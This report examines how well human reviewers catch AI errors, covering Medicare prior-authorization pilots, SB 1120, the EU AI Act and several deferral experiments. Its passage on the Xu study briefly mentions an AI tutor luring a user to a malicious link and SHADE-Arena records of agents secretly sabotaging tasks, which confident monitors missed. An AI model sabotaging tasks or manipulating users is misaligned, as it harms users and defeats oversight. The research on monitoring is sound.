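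*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. It took responsibility for the backlog and said it had dealt with most of the causes. CMS also asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

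The letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. But in a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two weeks from start to finish. A backlog also gives clinicians a reason to hurry, but nobody has published how long they spend on each refusal.

Congress may end the pilot before better data are available. The law that funds the pilot expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a ban on spending for it.

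### What the laws let a regulator measure

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI, algorithms and other software that health insurers use to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional, not the software, may deny, delay or change care on those grounds, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The wording is broad enough to include rule-based systems such as PxDx. However, federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 is unlikely to help patients assessed with nH Predict.

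Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone Article 14 for high-risk uses such as public benefit decisions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

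A European version of WISeR would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets healthcare benefits. For private health insurance, the list includes only risk assessment and pricing, so a claims tool might not qualify. PxDx would probably fall outside the Act, since it followed rules written entirely by people.

A 2024 US regulation requires many insurers to publish their approval rates, denial rates and response times for prior authorization requests. The 2025 figures were due by 31 March 2026, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. The published figures combine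 all medical services, so they can't reveal a problem with one kind of treatment.

| Rule | Reviewer's time per case | Share of denials overturned | Reviewer's power to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | No reporting duty, but inspectors could ask for records | No reporting duty | A clinician must make the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | System logs might show it | System logs might show reversals by the reviewer | The design must allow it, and a regulator could test this |
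| WISeR | Companies report only how quickly they respond | CMS tracks reversals to calculate payments | A clinician must confirm each refusal |
| US disclosure rule | Insurers publish only response times | Insurers publish appeal results | Not covered |

Response time is a poor substitute for review time, because a request can wait in a queue for three days and then get one second of a doctor's attention. Review time is useful for identifying reviews that hardly took place, but a long average is weak evidence of careful review, since an insurer could make its doctors keep each file open for two minutes.

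To test whether clinicians can disagree with the software in practice, a regulator could check how often each one rejects its advice, and whether those who do so most often get worse appraisals or lose their jobs. To find out whether the clinicians' decisions were right, it could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the cases the software flagged, including those the clinician approved and refusals that nobody appealed. With a record of the software's advice and the clinician's decision in each case, the regulator could then calculate how often clinicians catch the software's mistakes and how often they wrongly overrule it. CMS could start with WISeR, whose decisions it already audits.

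## Experiments on handing low-confidence cases to people

Outsiders can't easily check whether an insurer's doctors judge the flagged claims correctly. In an experiment, researchers already know the right answers, so they can measure what happens when a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to people.

Handing low-confidence cases to people improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on those cases. They may not, even though the AI does worst on them, because a question that is hard for an AI can be just as hard for a person.

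### Four more right answers out of 952

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used 1,886 questions from nine existing collections to test handing low-confidence cases to people. Some questions covered logic, reading comprehension, graduate-level science or facts that usually take a web search to find. Others showed a record of an AI assistant at work and asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 420 people recruited online answered the questions without the study's AI, with at least three people per question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its most common answer counted as the AI's answer.

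The researchers left out one collection because the AI answered almost every question in it correctly. They used 40% of the remaining 1,586 questions to choose thresholds and kept the other 952 for testing.

On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best rules for sending low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting it.

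People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have sent people exactly those questions and raised accuracy to about 78%. The actual rules achieved roughly a twentieth of that gain and kept the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of the questions.

### The AI's least confident answers

Xu and colleagues also picked out the questions the AI was least confident about, which made up about a tenth of most collections. The test set included 122 of these questions. New participants answered them with one of two kinds of help. Some saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For others, the AI split the question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and asked the person to help with the rest.

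| Share of answers that were right | AI was right (46 questions) | AI was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People shown two AI answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People given subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Giving each of these questions to one person without help would have produced worse results than keeping the AI's low-confidence answers. On average, people would have corrected about 15 of the AI's 76 errors and replaced 26 of its 46 right answers with wrong ones.

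When people saw the AI's two answers, they corrected about 19 errors and lost 18 right answers, for a net gain of about one question. Most of the improvement came from people keeping more of the AI's right answers. The small rise in corrected errors was not statistically significant.

People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who rejected the suggestions answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, but many of these questions had several options or none at all, so a person could correctly suspect the AI and still not know the answer.

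The two suggestions also came from a separate request, in which the model could search the web and run code, so one of them could be right even when the AI's main answer was wrong. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra information rather than from better teamwork between people and the AI.

The subtasks helped with questions that combined several facts, because people could look up each fact separately. They did not help at all with detecting suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link, but the model split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor was trying to harm the user. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold had a similar problem when its splitting step left out the answer options.

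Xu and colleagues also combined the AI's answers with people's answers to these 122 questions. The best threshold-based combination scored 41.8% with the majority's answers and 39.7% with individual people's answers, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The combinations were statistically significantly better than the AI in an analysis of individual people's answers, but not in an analysis of majority answers. With so few questions and such small differences, the second result seems safer to rely on.

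### Why confidence was a poor guide

To get the most right answers, a system should send a question to a person when:

probability that the person is right > probability that the AI is right

The AI's confidence estimates only its own chance of being right, not a person's. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the AI was right 19.3% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 12.5% of the time. Low confidence on such a question may be justified, but it is not a reason to ask a member of the public.

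Confidence also has to separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that the AUC for this was about 0.8 across the general set of questions, but about 0.5, no better than chance, on the three collections about suspicious behaviour. These results are more mixed than their summary, where they write that the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers.

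Recalibration couldn't fix this because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that had the same score, though it can make the scores better reflect how often answers are right.

The AI's errors on suspicious behaviour were also among those people could best correct. In SHADE-Arena, a collection of records in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its task, people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of the records. People tended to notice familiar kinds of fraud, such as inappropriate emails, while the AI noticed wrong amounts in routine payments. The AI was only 59.4% accurate on SHADE-Arena, but its confidence stayed high, so a rule that sent only low-confidence cases to people would have missed many of its errors.

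Xu and colleagues suggest using the type of task, or signals from inside the model that might reveal confident mistakes, to choose whether a person or the AI decides. They noticed the differences between people and the AI only after seeing the results, and some of the groups they compared were small, so both ideas need a separate test.

The participants were experienced online workers but not specialists, and a chemist would surely do better on the chemistry questions. The study is therefore weak evidence about expert reviewers, though many real review queues don't have experts either.

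### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Researchers often estimate the benefit of deferral without running the combined system. They combine the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps with people's accuracy, without AI, on the cases it would pass on. This assumes that people decide the same way whether or not an AI has first passed the case to them.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi et al., 2022) reported the first direct test of this assumption. Participants decided whether pictures from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Their accuracy depended on whether they were told that the AI had deferred and whether they were shown its prediction. The message that comes with a deferred case can therefore affect the result, even if the case and the person stay the same.

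Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption on medical decisions in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025). They recruited 259 US clinicians, mostly doctors, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. For each case, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing to it, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

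Clinicians worked through the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of an AI tool. One version showed a score for all three conditions, while the other replaced some of the scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before using the second version, clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that this message was not evidence for or against the condition.

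The researchers chose the hidden scores themselves. From the model's 135 predictions, they picked 28 that were right only about 10% of the time. These are the results for those 28:

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

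Wrong predictions clearly made the clinicians' diagnoses worse, and hiding them removed most of the harm. Treatment decisions recovered only about halfway.

Deferral also changed the kind of mistake clinicians made. They missed 46% of the conditions that were present, compared with 39% when they had no AI. That rise could be due to chance, but the 35% relative rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The average accuracy of 64% doesn't show this, because clinicians also diagnosed fewer conditions that weren't there.

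Clinicians may have taken a missing AI score for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had passed the test on what the message meant. This resembles the hypothesis in the MDEF-AI framework that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the scores still on the screen made the other conditions easier to think of. A third possibility is that deferral made the case seem harder and led clinicians to overthink it. They rated these cases as slightly more difficult, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

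The researchers chose the deferred predictions in a way that makes the result look better than a real system's would. An ordinary confidence score can't be expected to pick out predictions that are wrong 90% of the time. The least confident answers in Xu and colleagues' test were wrong 62% of the time. A real medical system would hide more correct predictions, and clinicians would lose the help those predictions give. On the 107 predictions that were not deferred, which were mostly right, seeing the AI's score raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to about 85%.

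The choice does have the advantage of separating the effect of deferral on people from the quality of the method that decides when to defer. Even with a nearly perfect method, clinicians did not behave quite as they did without AI. A hospital that estimated its results from clinicians' unaided accuracy would get the average about right but underestimate the number of untreated patients.

### Fact-checking: measure people first, then set the threshold

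Deferral did improve accuracy in a much larger experiment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20.

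Let *x* be the score a person sees, and *V*(*x*) the probability that the person then gives the right answer. Software that simply follows the score is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The system should give the statement to a person only when:

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

This makes the problem much simpler, because the researchers don't need to know why people are right or wrong. *V* includes the effects of people's knowledge, effort and biases. Once the researchers have measured *V*, they can calculate in advance how well different combinations of software and people should perform. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and not on how the system presents it or which cases the system handles without them.

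In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the score on the screen. The table gives estimates of accuracy at four scores.

| Score shown | Software that follows the score | People who see the score |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the software when the score was between 33% and 69%. Outside that range they did worse, although they could have matched the software by copying its answer. The best plan was therefore for the software to decide the high-confidence cases and for people to decide the uncertain ones.

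Agarwal and colleagues then tested this plan and several alternatives on new participants in September 2024. (The figure for software alone is a calculation.)

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's score | 68.9% |
| People, with the score | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified score that has three levels | 72.5% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software when confident, otherwise people without the score | 74.7% |
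| Software when confident, otherwise people with the score | 74.9% |

The best plan beat the software alone by 1.6 percentage points and people who saw the AI's score by 2.6, and both differences were statistically significant. It also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero. Scores on the uncertain statements, such as 57%, give people little information, and showing those scores made almost no difference.

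Predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 points of all these results, which is good evidence for the method. The main error was underestimating how well people did without an AI score. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements on which the AI is confident also tend to be slightly easier for people.

### Less effort, but too much self-confidence

People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's confidence score was near 100% than when it was near 50%, and they were less likely to look anything up. Showing the score on every statement reduced the use of outside sources from about 69% of statements to 63%.

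Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this loss of effort had a modest effect on accuracy. People did poorly on the confident cases more because they trusted their own judgment too much. They were wrong 29% of the time when they were completely sure that a statement was false, and 16% of the time when they were completely sure that it was true.

People responded to the AI's score about as strongly as they should have, but they gave their own view too much weight, so they overruled confident predictions too often. This is close to the opposite of automation bias. Automating the cases where the AI was confident prevented these overrides.

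Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with their group's earlier radiology study. People underused the AI's predictions there too, but because they underrated the AI. Hiding the prediction improved accuracy on some radiology cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best display for online fact-checkers will also suit its radiologists.

### Why the results differ

The gains in both experiments were small, at 1.6 points for fact-checking and 0.4 for Xu and colleagues' questions. The gain in the larger experiment was distinguishable from chance. But the results did differ on uncertain cases. People beat GPT-4o on the statements it was unsure about, while unaided people did worse than GPT-5-mini on its least confident answers.

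One reason is that the task was to judge whether statements were true. An AI that guesses is right half the time, and a person who finds one useful web page can do better. Xu and colleagues' collections included questions with many possible answers, and both people and the AI were usually wrong on some of them.

People also need information that the AI lacks. The fact-checkers, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web. People had the same advantage on FACTS Search, one of Xu and colleagues' question collections, because they could look up the answers while GPT-5-mini had to answer from memory. Accuracy there rose from 86.7% to 88.3% when people took over some of the uncertain questions. That is three more right answers out of 180, and the whole test gained four.

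Pay may also have mattered. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded right answers, while Xu and colleagues paid by the hour. Pay probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because a bonus would not have given the participants the knowledge of organic chemistry they lacked.

If people help mainly by looking things up, their advantage should shrink as models improve and gain web search. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best plan would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the software alone.

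Even that estimate may overstate how well people would do. It uses participants' accuracy on statements where GPT-4o had low confidence, and the statements where a much better model still has low confidence may be harder for everyone. Testing people on the newer model's low-confidence cases would settle this.

### When success is an assumption

Researchers planning a review system often have no measurements of its reviewers, so they assume a plausible number. Chatrath and colleagues used 90% in their study of clinical audits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used 80% to simulate checks on SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food.

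From October 2027, states that make too many SNAP payment errors will have to pay part of the benefits' cost. The limit is an error rate of 6%, measured in dollars overpaid or underpaid. Experienced staff can check cases before states pay, but they can't check every detail of every case. Chohlas-Wood compared two ways of choosing what to check. One is to use a statistical model to rank households by their risk of an error. The other is to have a language model read the case file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay slip.

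The simulation used real records of past errors but no real AI and no real reviewers. It assumed that:

- the AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the file
- 80% of its flags are correct
- reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors
- false flags waste time but never lead a reviewer to change a correct payment

The last two assumptions amount to a wrong-overrule rate of 20% and a catch rate of 100%. No group of reviewers in the experiments above came close to catching every AI error, though checking a pay slip may be much easier than their tasks.

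Under these assumptions, combining flags with risk scores brought 26 of 27 states (counting Washington, DC) below the limit. In states where risk scores alone could also do this, they typically required about seven times as much staff time.

Chohlas-Wood varied the assumed success rate of the reviewers. If they fixed only 60% of the flagged errors, the combined approach would still work in 24 states. The cost advantage is more sensitive to the assumption that reviewers without a flag find and fix the errors in a given part of a case only half the time. Raising that figure to 80% shrinks the cost ratio from about seven to 2.8. Flags still save money under all these assumptions, but the amount depends on two success rates that nobody has measured.

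None of the variations let reviewers accept a false flag. In practice, a tired reviewer might cut a family's benefit because the AI misread a document. Chohlas-Wood writes that it is still unclear whether AI can find errors reliably enough, and calls for pilots that measure how accurately reviewers handle flags. Those pilots should count both the false flags that reviewers accept and the correct ones they dismiss.

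### Thirty-five out of forty

Researchers sometimes infer that review worked from how often the reviewers agreed with the AI, rather than assuming a success rate. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) did this in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, which tested their company's tool for extracting information from clinical trial plans. They used GPT-5 to produce the reference answers for scoring the tool. For each item, it compared one human answer with two from other AI models, chose the best or wrote a new one, and gave a confidence rating.

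Two experts checked the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence, each taking half, and confirmed 35 of them. Both experts also checked 24 randomly chosen decisions and confirmed them all. Babaeipour and colleagues conclude that their reference answers were about as accurate as those from two people working independently.

The experts' five corrections show that they didn't approve everything automatically. But agreement depends on both the AI's accuracy and the reviewers' behaviour. If *q* is the share of AI decisions that are right, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-overrule rate:

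agreement = *q* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *c*)

Very different situations give the same 35 out of 40:

| GPT-5's right decisions | Catch rate | Wrong-overrule rate | Decisions confirmed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 100% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 35 | 5 |
| 20 | 25% | 0% | 35 | 15 |
| 40 | No errors to catch | 12.5% | 35 | 5 |

In the first row, review worked perfectly. In the third, the experts missed three-quarters of the errors, and in the last they only made the results worse. The published count is consistent with all of these outcomes. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would produce an even higher agreement figure.

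The 24 random checks have the same weakness, and the sample is small. Even if the experts made no mistakes, their confirming all 24 decisions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% in the decisions they didn't check.

Babaeipour and colleagues could have learned more by having the experts write their own answers before seeing GPT-5's, or by mixing in some deliberately wrong answers. With planted errors, the researchers could have measured what share the experts found.

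A separate experiment in the same paper better shows what reviewers add. Thirteen clinical research coordinators, who organise trials at hospitals and clinics, filled in spreadsheets from trial plans. For one plan they started with an empty sheet, and for another they corrected a sheet that an earlier version of the tool had filled in. Another AI model scored the results against the reference answers.

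| Score out of 100 | AI alone | Coordinator alone | AI, then coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join the trial | 78 | 97 | 94 |
| General information | 76 | 74 | 80 |
| Side effects and safety | 78 | 46 | 76 |
| Treatments | 69 | 56 | 67 |
| Requirements for trial sites | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| Schedule of visits | 71 | 66 | 69 |

Review made a large difference only to the rules on who can join a trial, the one category where coordinators working alone did much better than the AI. In the other five categories, the reviewed sheets scored within about 4 points of the AI's own work. The comparison is rough, because the coordinators' scores come from only 5 to 11 tasks per category, the AI's scores cover a different mix of trial plans, and AI models helped to write the reference answers. The coordinators liked the tool, and they finished in a median of 90 minutes instead of 150.
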